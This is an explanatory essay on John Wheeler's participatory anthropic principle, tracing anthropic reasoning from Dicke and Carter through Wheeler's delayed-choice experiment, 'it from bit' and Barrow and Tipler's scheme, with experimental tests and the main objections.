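# Wheeler's participatory anthropic principle and its place in anthropic reasoning

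## Anthropic explanation and Wheeler's first proposal, 1961 to 1977

The participatory anthropic principle (PAP) is the claim that observers are necessary to bring the universe into being. It grew out of the work of the American physicist John Archibald Wheeler (1911–2008). Wheeler developed the theory of nuclear fission with Niels Bohr and then, at Princeton, helped to revive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. In the memoir *John Archibald Wheeler*, his former student Thorne (2019) credits him with coining "black hole" and "wormhole" and describes how he pushed well-tested laws to extremes to see what would happen.

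The name "participatory anthropic principle" dates from 1986, when John Barrow and Frank Tipler included Wheeler's idea among the anthropic principles, which link what the universe is like to the fact that it contains observers. Most of these principles are much more modest than Wheeler's, and the most modest began as a calculation about stars.

### Dicke and the age of the universe

In 1937 the physicist Paul Dirac noticed that two enormous numbers roughly agree. The electric force between a proton and an electron is about 10³⁹ times the gravitational force between them, and the age of the universe is also about 10³⁹, measured in the time light takes to cross an electron. Dirac did not believe this was a coincidence. But the age of the universe keeps growing, while in ordinary physics the force ratio is constant. For the two numbers to agree at all times, Dirac concluded, gravity must weaken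 as the universe ages, with the gravitational constant G falling as 1/t, where t is the age of the universe.

Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, had a simpler explanation. Kragh (2010), in *The Road to the Anthropic Principle*, traces it from passing remarks in 1957 to a short letter in *Nature* in 1961. Observers need carbon and other elements heavier than helium. Stars make these elements and scatter them when they die, so observers cannot exist until some stars have died. Observers also need a star that is still burning, and stars eventually burn out. Anyone who measures the age of the universe should therefore find that it is roughly the lifetime of a typical star.

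That lifetime depends on the same constants that Dirac used. Dicke defined N₁ = ħc/GM², which measures how weak gravity is, where M is the mass of the proton, c the speed of light and ħ Planck's constant divided by 2π. It is about 10³⁸. His second number, N₂, is the age of the universe in units of ħ/Mc², about 10⁴². A crude theory of hydrogen-burning stars gives a lifetime of N₁ × ħ/Mc². If the age of the universe equals that lifetime, then N₂ ≈ N₁, and G does not need to change. The two numbers agree only to within a few powers of ten, but that is still striking for numbers this large.

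The argument takes the weakness of gravity as given. In the same letter, Dicke tried to account for that weakness with Mach's principle, the idea that a body's inertia comes from the rest of the matter in the universe, but he conceded that the answer might not satisfy. The argument explains why the age of the universe should match. Ellis (2011), in *Editorial note to “Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology”*, quotes Dicke's statement that the age "is not a random choice from a wide range of possible choices". Philosophers now call this an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because observers can only observe places, times and universes that have observers in them. The argument does not give observers any influence over the universe's age.

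Dirac replied that he preferred his own view because it allowed life to continue forever, whereas Dicke's allowed habitable planets to exist only for a limited period. This is a weak reason to believe that G varies. According to *The Anthropic Principle* (1999), a section of a cosmology textbook, geology also counts against Dirac, because stronger gravity in the past would have made the Sun hotter than the evidence from rocks allows.

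### Carter's weak and strong principles

Brandon Carter, an Australian-born physicist at Cambridge, turned Dicke's argument into a general rule. He had stayed with Wheeler as a postdoc in 1968, and Wheeler got him to speak on the subject, first at Princeton in 1970 and then in Cracow in September 1973, at a meeting for the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth. Kragh thinks that in Cracow he was standing in for a speaker who did not turn up. The lecture came out in 1974. Carter (1983) later explained that he had wanted an attitude midway between primitive anthropocentrism and its opposite, the dogma that our situation cannot be special in any respect.

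In *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, Carter states the weak principle as the claim that our location is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers". Location includes time, so this covers Dicke's argument. The strong principle is that the universe as a whole, including its fundamental constants, "must be such as to admit the creation of observers" at some point.

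Carter used that "must" to express an inference, as when someone sees a wet street and says it must have rained. The word has caused a great deal of trouble because it can sound as if something obliged the universe to produce observers. Carter explained it with a play on Descartes, *cogito ergo mundus talis est* ("I think, therefore the world is such as it is"). The thinking is evidence about the world and does not make the world that way. Ellis also reads Carter as taking observers for granted and deducing things from them.

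A universe that recollapsed before stars had time to age would contain no observers, so their existence sets a minimum for the universe's total lifetime. In a universe with too much negative curvature, matter would fly apart before it could condense into galaxies. From these two limits one could almost predict that the density of matter should be near the value that divides eternal expansion from recollapse, another coincidence that had puzzled people. Carter also noted that the nuclear force is only just strong enough to bind protons and neutrons into nuclei. If it were somewhat weaker, hydrogen would be the only element.

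Both the weak and strong principles support deductions, but they differ in whether those deductions explain what we observe. Carter held that an argument from the weak principle can be a complete physical explanation. The universe contains many places and epochs, including barren ones, so a selection effect can operate among them. The constants have no such variety, at least if there is only one universe. We can therefore correctly infer that the nuclear force is strong enough for chemistry without knowing why it is.

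Carter needed more than one universe to get an explanation. He said that one could, "as a last resort", suppose a world ensemble, now usually called a multiverse, containing universes with every conceivable combination of constants and starting conditions. Observers arise only in an exceptional "cognizable subset" of these universes, so any observer is bound to find the features common to that whole subset. Kragh attaches this requirement to the weak principle, but Carter's text clearly attaches it to the strong one.

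Carter's worked example was the weakness of gravity, which Dicke's argument from observers had taken as given. Heavier stars carry their heat outwards mainly by radiation and lighter ones mainly by convection, and the actual constants only just allow both kinds to exist. If gravity were somewhat stronger, every ordinary star would be a radiative blue one. Carter guessed that planets may form only around stars that have gone through a strongly convective phase. If so, stronger gravity would mean no planets and presumably no observers. If we also assume that most universes have force strengths closer to 1 than gravity's tiny value, observers should typically find gravity about as strong as planets permit, which is roughly what we find. The argument has many steps, and Carter called the one about planets highly speculative. He also said he would be happier with a deeper mathematical theory from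 which the constants could be derived.

### Superposition and the measurement problem

Carter made the ensemble sound less extravagant by comparing it to the interpretation of quantum mechanics that Wheeler's student Hugh Everett published in 1957. Wheeler's proposal depends on the problem Everett was trying to solve.

The usual introduction is the two-slit experiment, which Davies also uses in *John Archibald Wheeler and the clash of ideas*. Light passes through two narrow slits and reaches a screen as photons, particles of light that each leave a single spot. Yet the spots build up into bright and dark bands that only overlapping waves produce. Quantum mechanics describes each photon by a wavefunction that is the sum of both routes, ψ₁ + ψ₂, called a superposition. The chance of a photon landing at a given point is |ψ₁ + ψ₂|², which in general differs from |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|², and this difference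 produces the bands. If an experimenter puts a detector at the slits to see which one each photon goes through, every photon is found at one slit or the other and the bands vanish.

Before the measurement there are several possibilities, and after it there is one result. The probability of each outcome is the squared size of its share in the wavefunction, a rule due to Max Born. Nobody disputes these probabilities, but people disagree about how, or whether, the several possibilities become one result. This is called the measurement problem. It arises because Schrödinger's equation, which governs how wavefunctions change, does not reduce the possibilities to one. Applied to the photon and the detector together, the equation gives a superposition of a detector that has fired and a detector that has not, which no one has ever seen.

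Bohr's usual answer was that a measurement ends with an irreversible act of amplification, such as the click of a Geiger counter. Everett held that every outcome happens, each on its own branch of the universe, and that an observer on one branch sees only that one. Others brought in the observer's mind, and Wheeler leaned that way for a time. In a paper for a 1974 conference, which Jaeger (2023) quotes at length in *On Wheeler's Quantum Circuit*, he argued that a counter's pulse is only guaranteed to be indelible once it has entered someone's consciousness, since a good enough set of mirrors could in principle send all the outgoing particles back and undo it. He later dropped this requirement and asked only for registration, meaning an irreversible record.

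### From observer to participator

Wheeler introduced his new vocabulary in a 1971 lecture, "Beyond the End of Time", in which he asked whether the universe might "in some strange sense be 'brought into being'" by those who participate in it. The passage also appears about 1,200 pages into *Gravitation*, the 1973 textbook he wrote with Charles Misner and Kip Thorne, where many physics students must have read it. Wheeler wanted "participator" to replace "observer", which suggested to him a man watching from behind a thick glass wall.

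In a 1973 essay, Wheeler wrote that to observe even an electron, one has to smash the glass between observer and world, reach in, and install equipment. Equipment for measuring the electron's position rules out equipment for measuring its momentum. The experimenter chooses which to install, and the measurement leaves the electron in a different state. This is textbook quantum mechanics, but the further claim that the universe itself is in some sense participatory goes beyond it. Choosing what to measure does not bring the electron into existence, and in these early passages Wheeler offers the larger claim mostly as a question.

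Wheeler was still open to the idea of other universes in the early 1970s. Thorne remembers a lunch in 1971 at which Wheeler told him and Richard Feynman that the laws of physics must have come into being with the big bang, and that there were surely other universes with other laws. Feynman remarked that Wheeler had always sounded crazy, but that there was often a powerful kernel of truth beneath the craziness. In a 1974 book Wheeler wrote of a "biological selection of physical constants", and observed that selection requires a range of options. He thought a universe that collapses and re-forms with new constants each time might supply them, which is very nearly Carter's ensemble with the universes occurring one after another.

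*Is Physics Legislated by Cosmogony?* (1975), which Wheeler wrote with C. M. Patton, goes further, proposing that the quantum principle came on "Day One" and that geometry and particles were somehow built out of it afterwards. It also introduces the universe as a self-excited circuit, in which the universe gives rise to observers, who give it a meaningful existence. Wheeler later learned, and acknowledged in print, that the philosopher Schelling had proposed something similar in the 1840s.

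### The four lines of evidence

Wheeler's fullest early statement of the proposal is "Genesis and Observership", a lecture he gave to a congress of logicians and philosophers of science in London, Ontario, in August 1975. He revised it the following spring and published it in 1977. In it he offered four lines of evidence on how the universe came into being.

Wheeler began with gravitational collapse. General relativity predicts that a heavy enough star will collapse until its density becomes infinite and spacetime ends, and that a closed universe will do the same. Seen from outside, the collapsed star is a black hole with a mass, a charge and a spin. No measurement can recover how many protons and neutrons went into it, so the law that conserves their number no longer has anything to apply to. Wheeler extended this argument to all the laws of physics, concluding that none can be permanent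 because they can't be stated without space and time, which collapse destroys.

Blum and Furlan (2022) show in *How John Wheeler lost his faith in the law* that this is much less obvious than Wheeler made it sound. The argument requires both that every known law fails in collapse and that no undiscovered law takes over. For most of the 1960s he had expected a quantum theory of gravity to take over. That is still the natural expectation, so the strength of the lecture's first line of evidence depends on how good his reasons were for abandoning it.

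Wheeler also saw no way for physics to end at a smallest object or most basic field, or to go on down forever. He suggested that the levels might instead close into a loop, with the observer linking the last to the first. He had already tried to build everything out of particles, and then out of curved spacetime. But his phrase "no way is evident" describes only the state of physics in 1975, and a loop is no better understood than the two options he wanted to reject.

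Wheeler saw two possible anthropic explanations for why the physical constants suit life. The first, Carter's, was that there is an ensemble of universes, only a very small fraction of which can have life in them. The second was that the mechanism by which a universe comes into being is "meaningless or unworkable or both" unless that universe is guaranteed to produce observers somewhere, for at least a short time in its history.

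This changes the meaning of Carter's "must". On the first branch, many lifeless universes exist unobserved. On the second, a universe cannot come into existence without observers, so there can be no constants at all unless they are fit for life. Wheeler preferred the second branch, and years later he attacked the ensemble outright. The two branches omit other possibilities, though. A deeper theory could fix the constants without reference to life, which is the answer Carter had said he would like best, or their fitness for life could be a coincidence.

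The last line of evidence was the quantum, and Wheeler's case depends mostly on it, since it is the only one of the four that offers anything like a mechanism. His example was polarised light that, as we reckon it today, set out three years ago and will reach an analyser two years from now. How an observer decides to set the analyser then affects what anyone can say about the photons. Wheeler saw no difference in principle between those five years of travel and ten billion, which would take the light back to before there was life to observe it. In that sense, he said, it was "incontrovertible that the observer is participator in genesis". The delayed-choice experiment is his later, sharper version of the example. Standard quantum theory implies that what we can say about old photons depends on a later measurement, but the claim that the measurement helped to create the world they came from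 is Wheeler's extrapolation. A physicist who follows Everett, for example, can reject that claim and still accept every prediction about the analyser.

Wheeler called the result, "observership is the mechanism of genesis", a working hypothesis. He wrote that it might never have testable consequences "unless and until one discovers how to derive" from it the existence and structure of quantum mechanics. This would be difficult, because his argument uses quantum mechanics as its best evidence, while the derivation would have to start from acts of observation and arrive at superposition and Born's rule without assuming either. He had no such derivation in 1977, a year after he moved to the University of Texas. Misner, Thorne and Zurek (2009), in *John Wheeler, relativity, and quantum information*, recall that he did try to find one, starting from the quantum jump itself.

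## Wheeler's case for a universe built by observation, 1978 to 1990

In 1978 Wheeler replaced the polarised light of his earlier lecture with a simpler apparatus, and he based most of his later case on it. The clearest account is in *Law Without Law* (1983), which he compiled from four papers of the preceding years.

### The beam splitter

A half-silvered mirror splits a beam of light, letting half through and reflecting the rest. Ordinary mirrors then steer the two halves along routes A and B to a point where they cross. Two photon counters stand beyond the crossing, one in line with each route. The experimenter can leave the crossing point empty or put a second half-silvered mirror there.

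When the crossing point is empty, each photon sets off one counter or the other, and nobody can predict which. Out of a million photons, each counter gets half a million, give or take about 500. A click in the counter in line with route A seems to mean that the photon took route A.

With the second mirror in place, the waves from the two routes mix. If the experimenter adjusts it properly, they cancel on the way to one counter and reinforce on the way to the other, so every photon arrives at the same counter. More generally, if the crests of one wave lag behind those of the other by a phase φ, the chances of a photon arriving at the two counters are cos²(φ/2) and sin²(φ/2). Without the second mirror, each chance is 1/2, whatever φ is. The waves interfere this way even when the photons go through one at a time, so each photon seems to have taken both routes.

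Einstein thought it absurd that a photon should take one route and also both. Bohr replied that these are two different experiments, and nobody can do both at once. Wheeler's delayed-choice experiment challenges the idea that the photon somehow responds, at the first mirror, to the arrangement that lies ahead, and takes one route or both accordingly. The experimenter waits until the photon has passed the first mirror and almost reached the point where the routes cross before deciding whether to insert the second mirror. Quantum mechanics predicts the same counts as if the experimenter had decided the day before.

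Wheeler called this "a strange inversion of the normal order of time", which makes it sound as though the late choice affects the early photon. He put it better a few years later in *World as system self-synthesized by quantum networking* (Wheeler, 1988), where he stressed that the delay makes no difference to the outcome and concluded that it is wrong to say the photon took one route or both. He compared the photon to a "great smoky dragon", with a sharp tail where it enters, sharp teeth where it bites a counter, and only smoke in between.

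The apparatus can in principle be any size. In 1979 astronomers reported that two quasars, 0957+561 A and B, six seconds of arc apart, were probably two images of one quasar. A galaxy between the quasar and the Earth bends its light around both sides. The two routes are about 50,000 light years apart as they pass the galaxy, and they meet again at the Earth. Wheeler proposed to feed the light from each image into an optical fibre, add a loop to one fibre to make up the difference in travel time, and let the fibres cross. An astronomer could spend the day deciding whether to put a half-silvered mirror at the crossing, then wait perhaps an hour for a photon that had passed the galaxy billions of years earlier. This has remained a thought experiment. Light takes about fourteen months longer by one route than the other, so the loop would need most of a light year of fibre.

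### Twenty questions

Wheeler used a party game to explain what the experimenter contributes. In twenty questions, one guest leaves the room, the others agree on a word, and the guest returns and tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. In Wheeler's version, the others secretly agree not to pick a word. Each can answer as he likes, provided he has in mind some word that fits his answer and all the earlier ones. The answers come more and more slowly, until the guest asks whether the word is "cloud" and everyone says yes, laughing.

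No word had been chosen when the guest walked in. His questions helped to produce it, and different questions, or the same ones in a different order, would have led to another word. But he could not simply decide that it would be "cloud", because the other players supplied the answers, and all of them were limited by the need for consistency. Similarly, an experimenter chooses whether to measure an electron's position or its momentum but cannot choose the result. Wheeler called this observer-participancy, meaning that an observer uses a device to make a measurement and gets a result that nothing had fixed beforehand.

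He admitted that the comparison "misses much". The game has few players and soon ends, while observation goes on, and it is very hard to say where the community of observers begins and ends. The comparison has two bigger gaps. The players can say yes or no as they please, whereas φ fixes the chances at the two counters exactly. The players, the room and the English language also exist before the first question. The game is a good picture of how a measurement gets its result, but it takes for granted most of what an account of the universe's beginning needs to explain.

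### From the photon to the universe

Wheeler's argument in *Law Without Law* goes roughly like this:

1. No elementary quantum phenomenon is a phenomenon until something registers it.
2. The past has no existence except in the records of the present.
3. Perhaps everything, including space and time, consists of such acts of registration.
4. If so, the universe is a self-excited circuit, and late observations give reality to its whole history, back to the big bang.

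The opening claim is close to Bohr's view and is largely a rule that physicists should not talk about a route nobody has measured. The claim about the past is much stronger, because it limits what existed as well as what we can say about it. Wheeler only asked whether everything consists of registrations, and he said that physicists were about as far as they could be from knowing enough to answer.

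Wheeler moves within a single paragraph from a claim about what we can say to a claim about what exists. He first writes that present choices of measurement decide "what we have the right to say" about past events. Two sentences later, he writes that registering equipment has "an undeniable part in bringing about that which appears to have happened". He still hedges with "appears", but when he gets to the self-excited circuit, he says that acts of observation "give tangible 'reality' to the universe". The beam splitter supports the first statement, but it supports the last only with some further reason to think that whatever we have no right to describe did not exist.

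After a talk in 1989, the physicist N. G. van Kampen asked Wheeler whether he meant that the observer influences the observed object. Wheeler replied that the observer "does not influence the past". By choosing a question, the observer decides which feature of the object he will have the right to make a clear statement about. This answer is consistent with the self-excited circuit only if there was no definite past to influence, which is the point in dispute.

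Wheeler's argument also has a problem of scale. He distinguished his view from Bishop Berkeley's doctrine that to be is to be perceived. A dab of paint in a gallery sends about 50,000 photons into a visitor's eye each second, with random fluctuations of only about 224, so the visitor's choices make no noticeable difference to it. A tree that falls unseen leaves so much evidence that investigators could later establish the fall beyond doubt. Wheeler accepted that observation hardly influences events this large. But stars and galaxies are larger still, so to include them in the circuit he needs the idea that everything consists of registrations. The delayed-choice experiment gives no evidence for that idea.

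### Registration, consciousness and communication

Wheeler had dropped his 1974 appeal to the mind when he wrote in *Law Without Law* that consciousness "has nothing whatsoever to do with the quantum process". For him, a blackened grain of silver bromide in a photographic film was enough to complete a measurement, whether or not anyone developed the film. He worried about calling such amplification "irreversible", because every amplifier has a finite amplification factor and nobody could say how large it had to be.

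This creates a difficulty for a participatory universe. If a grain of silver bromide is enough for registration, then presumably a crystal on a lifeless planet is too, and registration needs no observers. Wheeler restored their role by appealing to communication. *Information, Physics, Quantum* (Wheeler 1989) defines an observer-participant as someone who operates an observing device and takes part in the making of meaning. Wheeler followed the philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal in defining meaning as "the joint product of all the evidence" available to those who communicate. An investigator might slice a rock and photograph the track of a cosmic ray that struck it a billion years ago, but an asteroid might then destroy him, his photographs and the rock before he could tell anyone. There would have been a record, but it would have contributed nothing to meaning, or at least not then.

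Wheeler did not limit the communicators to humans. He said that the distinction between the unconscious and the conscious was beginning to blur as computers developed, and that people might one day have to broaden their definition of a "who".

Jaeger objects that Wheeler conflates recording data with interpreting it. Scientists have to communicate before they can agree on what a click means. But this agreement concerns what they know about the world, and it's hard to see how it could make the world exist.

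### Laboratory and satellite tests

Several laboratories had tried the delayed-choice experiment by the late 1980s, but none had both used true single photons and made the choice too late for any signal to reach the photon at the first mirror. Jacques, Wu and colleagues did both in *Experimental realization of Wheeler's delayed-choice GedankenExperiment* (2007). Their photons came one at a time from a single defect in a tiny diamond and travelled through an apparatus 48 metres long. Next to its far end, a device that draws random numbers from quantum noise chose the arrangement for each photon, and a fast optical switch had the effect of inserting or removing the second mirror within 40 nanoseconds. A signal carrying the choice at the speed of light would have met the photon about halfway along the apparatus.

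The results matched the predictions of quantum mechanics. With the second mirror in effect present, the counts rose and fell with φ at a visibility of 94 per cent. Visibility is the difference between the highest and lowest counts divided by their sum, so 100 per cent means perfect interference. With the mirror in effect absent, the interference disappeared, and the counters identified the route with an error below 1 per cent. The experiment also works with matter. *Delayed-choice gedanken experiments and their realizations* (Ma, Kofler and Zeilinger, 2014) describes a version with single atoms.

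Vedovato, Agnesi and colleagues (2017), in *Extending Wheeler's delayed-choice experiment to Space*, bounced very faint laser pulses off two satellites between about 1,260 and 1,770 kilometres away. The two "routes" were arrival times 3.5 nanoseconds apart, and a random number generator chose the measurement while the light was returning to the ground. The interference visibility was about 40 per cent, which they attributed to imperfect optics. When the generator chose the other measurement, they could tell the route 91 per cent of the time for one satellite and 95 per cent for the other. If the photons had simply been particles at least 91 per cent of the time, the visibility could not have exceeded 9 per cent.

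The newest version makes both half-silvered mirrors optional. In *Experimental realization of Wheeler's delayed-choice experiment with dual selections*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of entangled photons, whose results are correlated even though neither photon has a definite state of its own. Measuring one photon in a certain way has the same effect on the combined results as putting the first mirror in the other photon's path. Three extra metres of fibre delayed this measurement until after the other photon had reached its detector. Interference appeared only when both mirrors were in effect present, with a visibility of up to 97.4 per cent. The plate that set the late measurement seems to have stayed at one angle during each run, so the measurement was delayed but the choice of what to measure was not.

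The late measurement in this experiment does not influence the past, although the experiment looks like the best case yet for such an influence. If the late measurement puts the first mirror in, the clicks at the detector that can show interference fall into two groups according to the partner photon's result, with probabilities (1 + cos φ)/4 and (1 − cos φ)/4. If it leaves the first mirror out, the two groups have probabilities of 1/4 each. The detector's total is 1/2 in both cases. The late measurement affects only how the experimenters can sort clicks they already have, and only one way of sorting them reveals the interference.

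### A classical model with a settled past

Wheeler's own version has no partner photon to sort by. For that case, Chaves, Lemos and Pienaar (2017), in *Causal modeling the delayed choice experiment*, found a simple model in which the past is definite. Each photon carries a hidden label from the start, which is 0 with probability cos²(φ/2) and 1 with probability sin²(φ/2). The label does not depend on the later choice. If the second mirror is in, the label determines which counter clicks. If the mirror is out, the label has no effect and each counter is equally likely to click.

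This reproduces every prediction for the experiment without anything travelling back in time, and without assuming that the photon had no properties until someone measured it. The delayed choice rules out a photon that turns into a particle or a wave at the first mirror to suit the arrangement ahead. But Chaves and colleagues point out that this idea could not have worked anyway, because it ties the photon's early state to a choice that has not yet been made. Reordering the steps also removes the mystery. *Delayed choice experiments* (2023) proves that a version of Wheeler's experiment without the delay ends in exactly the same quantum state.

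Chaves and colleagues then looked for an experiment that their model could not explain. They kept the second mirror in place and had the experimenter choose a small late shift in φ instead. The counts for four ways of preparing the photon and two late shifts can be combined into a number that must be 0 for any classical label with only two values, provided that nothing acts backwards in time, but that can reach 1 in quantum theory. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *A loophole-free Wheeler-delayed-choice experiment*, measured 0.778 when they counted only the photon pairs they detected. When they allowed for the photons they missed, the figure fell to 0.0268, still 44 standard deviations from zero.

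This rules out two-valued labels, but not labels with more values or models with enough backward influence. More importantly, ruling out a classical model is not evidence that observers create the past, because ordinary quantum theory predicts the same numbers without any such claim. Jaeger adds that these experiments concern whether a property of the photon is definite, not whether the photon exists. He compares the case to a historian who works out from a surviving text what colour Caesar's clothes were on a certain day. The text makes the colour knowable, but it did not give the clothes that colour.

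### It from bit

In 1989 Wheeler restated the programme as "it from bit". A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and he proposed that every particle, every field and even spacetime gets its existence from such answers. A photon, for example, is what we infer from a counter's click. We learn the strength of a magnetic field from a shift in an interference pattern, and the pattern consists only of many clicks.

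These examples show that we learn about things through yes-or-no records, which is a weaker claim. Wheeler's black hole example is better. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had found that the surface area of a black hole measures its entropy, the amount of information about its contents that outsiders have lost. If we divide the surface into patches of 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, times the Planck area (2.6 × 10⁻⁶⁶ square centimetres), each patch corresponds to one bit. Here the size of a physical object does equal a number of bits. But no outside observer can read those bits, so they fit oddly with the idea of a universe built from answers that observers have obtained.

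If registered answers make up the world, there have to be enough of them. Wheeler estimated the number needed from the entropy of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the big bang. He assumed that space is finite and closed, the three-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a ball, with a radius R of 1.25 × 10²⁸ centimetres (13.2 billion light years), and he used a temperature T of 2.735 K:

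number of bits = log₂e × (8π⁴/45) × (RkT/ħc)³

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. The last bracket is about 1.49 × 10²⁹, and its cube is about 3.3 × 10⁸⁷. Multiplying the cube by 8π⁴/45, about 17.3, gives the entropy in natural units, and multiplying that by log₂e, about 1.44, gives about 8 × 10⁸⁸ bits.

Everyone on Earth together could never supply that many bits. Wheeler replied that observers of all times contribute, including those billions of years from now, so it would be wrong to count only the observers so far. He said that no other prediction left his idea so clearly open to refutation. However, he calculated only the bits needed and never the bits available, so the two could not be compared.

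The number of bits needed has also grown a great deal. Wheeler's estimate leaves out black holes, although his own rule gives their bit counts. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with about four million times the mass of the Sun, comes to more than 10⁹⁰ bits, well above his total for the whole universe. The count rises with the square of the mass, and many galaxies contain much heavier black holes, so the total for the visible universe is above 10¹⁰⁰.

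The assumption that space is closed looks doubtful too. Measurements by the Planck satellite, combined with galaxy surveys, show that space is flat to within about half a per cent. Space could still be closed, but its radius would have to be at least about 200 billion light years. That is about fifteen times Wheeler's figure, and because his formula cubes the radius, a radius that large would multiply his count by more than 3,000. If space is infinite, the number of bits needed is also infinite, unless there is some reason to count only the part we can see.

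### Wheeler's two tests

*Law Without Law* ends with two tests of the idea. The first is to derive quantum theory, as Wheeler had called for in 1977, but this time from the requirement that everything must have a way to come into being. He thought that his former student William Wootters had made the best start, by asking how well an observer can tell two populations apart.

Suppose that 67.3 per cent of one tribe have grey eyes and 32.7 per cent have blue, and that a second tribe has the reverse. In another pair of tribes, 75 per cent of each have brown eyes, with 20.7 per cent grey and 4.3 per cent blue in one tribe and the reverse in the other. A traveller who meets sixteen members of an unknown tribe can identify it about equally well in both cases, even though the percentages differ by about 35 points in the first pair and only 16 in the second. The right measure of how easily two tribes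 can be told apart is the angle between two arrows, one for each tribe, whose components are the square roots of the tribe's proportions. That angle is about 20 degrees for both pairs.

Quantum mechanics also works with quantities whose squares are probabilities, so the result is suggestive. But the tribe example needs only real numbers, while quantum mechanics uses complex ones, which involve the square root of −1. To get these, Wheeler appealed to complementarity, the rule that measuring one quantity can exclude measuring another. Complementarity is one of the main features of quantum theory, so the derivation assumes part of what it is meant to explain. In 1989 the rest of the derivation was still the first item on his list of things to do.

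Wheeler's second test was a prediction that every law of physics, pushed far enough, is statistical and approximate. His model was the second law of thermodynamics. A gas almost always spreads evenly through its container, although no single molecule obeys any rule about spreading. If all laws arose like this, from huge numbers of random events, they should all fail slightly somewhere. But Wheeler did not say how large the failures should be, so any experiment that finds none might have been too crude to detect them.

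The prediction is also hard to reconcile with another of his favourite ideas, that conservation laws in theories such as electromagnetism and general relativity follow from the geometric fact that a boundary has no boundary of its own. For example, the edge of a disc is a circle, and a circle has no ends. This fact holds exactly, so if energy and charge are conserved because of it, their conservation can fail only if spacetime itself is an approximation. Wheeler believed that it was but had not shown it.

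## The name given in 1986 and the objections to the principle

Wheeler urged two younger colleagues, John Barrow and Frank Tipler, to finish a long book on anthropic reasoning, and he wrote its foreword. Barrow was an astronomer at the University of Sussex, and Tipler was a mathematical physicist at Tulane University in New Orleans. *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (Barrow and Tipler, 1986) gave Wheeler's idea the name it still has and included it in a scheme of four principles.

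### Barrow and Tipler's scheme

Barrow and Tipler's weak anthropic principle is that the values we observe for physical quantities are not all equally probable. The values must allow for places where carbon-based life can evolve and for a universe old enough for it to have done so. They regard this principle as uncontroversial, and it covers Dicke's argument about the age of the universe.

Barrow and Tipler's strong principle is that the universe "must" have whatever properties make it possible for life to arise in it sooner or later. Carter's "must" expressed an inference from the fact that observers exist. Barrow and Tipler leave out that starting point, so their sentence reads like a law the universe has to obey. John Leslie and Nick Bostrom later criticised their scheme for departing from Carter.

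Barrow and Tipler offer three readings of the strong principle:

- A. There is one possible universe, "designed" with the goal of producing and sustaining observers.
- B. "Observers are necessary to bring the Universe into being."
- C. Our universe can exist only if an ensemble of other, different universes exists as well.

Reading B is the participatory anthropic principle. Reading C is stranger than Carter's world ensemble because it says that our universe could not exist without others. Carter needed other universes only to explain the constants.

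The last of the four, the final anthropic principle, is that intelligent information-processing must arise and will then never die out. Barrow and Tipler proposed it because they thought that if life had to appear but vanished before it had any large effect on the universe, it would be hard to see why it had to appear at all. This argument will persuade only someone who already thinks that life has a purpose.

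Barrow and Tipler describe the participatory principle without adopting it. They warn readers not to infer their own views from the book, and they call the strong and final principles "quite speculative". Their preference is clearer in their chapter on quantum mechanics, where they ask what reduces the several possibilities in a wavefunction to one result, a change physicists call collapse. If we doubt that one observer can cause collapse, we should also doubt that a second observer watching the first can cause it, or a third watching them both.

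Barrow and Tipler see five possible ways to stop this series: only one mind exists, every conscious being can collapse wavefunctions, a community of conscious beings collapses them together, an Ultimate Observer at the end of time collapses them, or they never collapse. Barrow and Tipler connect Wheeler with the community option, although he told them he saw no way to make it mathematically precise. The Ultimate Observer is an extrapolation from Wheeler's views, and they admit it is very vague. They base their own cosmology on the last option, which is Everett's. If wavefunctions never collapse, observers can't create anything by collapsing them, so reading B was of little use to Barrow and Tipler.

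### Wheeler's wording, and Wigner's view

The book credits Wheeler with coining the name "Participatory Anthropic Principle", but a later chapter calls the principle "our definition". Wheeler's own phrase was "the participatory principle". *Contextual completeness and a classification scheme for theories* (Jaroszkiewicz, 2018) quotes Wheeler as saying that we could not even imagine a universe without observers "somewhere and for some stretch of time", because acts of observer-participancy are the universe's "very building materials".

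Barrow and Tipler's sentence gives Wheeler's conclusion without his reason for it. "Bring into being" suggests that observers act on the universe from outside, whereas for Wheeler the universe is made of acts of observation. Wheeler's passage also ends with his usual rule that no phenomenon is a phenomenon until it is "observed (or registered)", and the words in brackets distinguish his view from Eugene Wigner's.

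Wigner, a Hungarian-American physicist, argued in 1961 that consciousness causes collapse. His argument builds on Erwin Schrödinger's story of a cat in a closed box with a device that kills it if a radioactive atom decays. Suppose a friend looks into the box. Schrödinger's equation by itself gives a sum of two states, one in which the friend sees a dead cat and one in which the friend sees a live one. If the collapse happens only when Wigner asks what the friend saw, the friend was in "suspended animation" until answering. Wigner thought this absurd and concluded that the friend's own mind had already caused the collapse.

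Religion Online's *Quantum Observership Cosmology* attributes to both Wheeler and Wigner the view that physical things exist by being perceived. This is wrong about the later Wheeler, who thought that a grain of silver bromide could complete a measurement. Barrow and Tipler distinguish the two men's positions, and name Wheeler as a defender of the view that the Geiger counter is the true observer. Wheeler is partly to blame for the confusion, because he leaned towards Wigner's view in 1974 and said in his 1977 lecture that a universe must be guaranteed to produce "life, consciousness and observership". Wigner had given up the idea by the end of the 1970s.

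### A detector or a mind

The main objection to the principle arises once Wheeler's view is separated from Wigner's. Folger's *Does the Universe Exist if We're Not Looking?* reports that Wheeler, at 90, still held that inanimate matter could complete an observation. His example was a particle that radium emits in the Earth's crust. The particle has many possible directions until it hits something, perhaps a piece of mica, and leaves a trail of disrupted atoms. Wheeler thought that ordinary matter and radiation complete most observations. If so, the principle would require only that a universe contain interactions that leave traces, which is not an anthropic requirement.

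The alternative is to require minds, as the Stanford cosmologist Andrei Linde did in the same article when he asked of a recording device, "who will read what is written on this recording device?" But if observers are necessary, the billions of years before there were any need explaining. John Bell made fun of this problem in "Quantum Mechanics for Cosmologists" (1981). He asked whether the wavefunction of the world went uncollapsed for thousands of millions of years until a single-celled creature appeared, or a little longer until there was someone with a PhD. Linde's answer is that the universe looks as if it had existed all along. Anyone who opens Schrödinger's box after a week finds either a live cat or a smelly piece of meat, with evidence of a week's history in either case. This fits our evidence, but a universe that really did exist all along would leave the same evidence.

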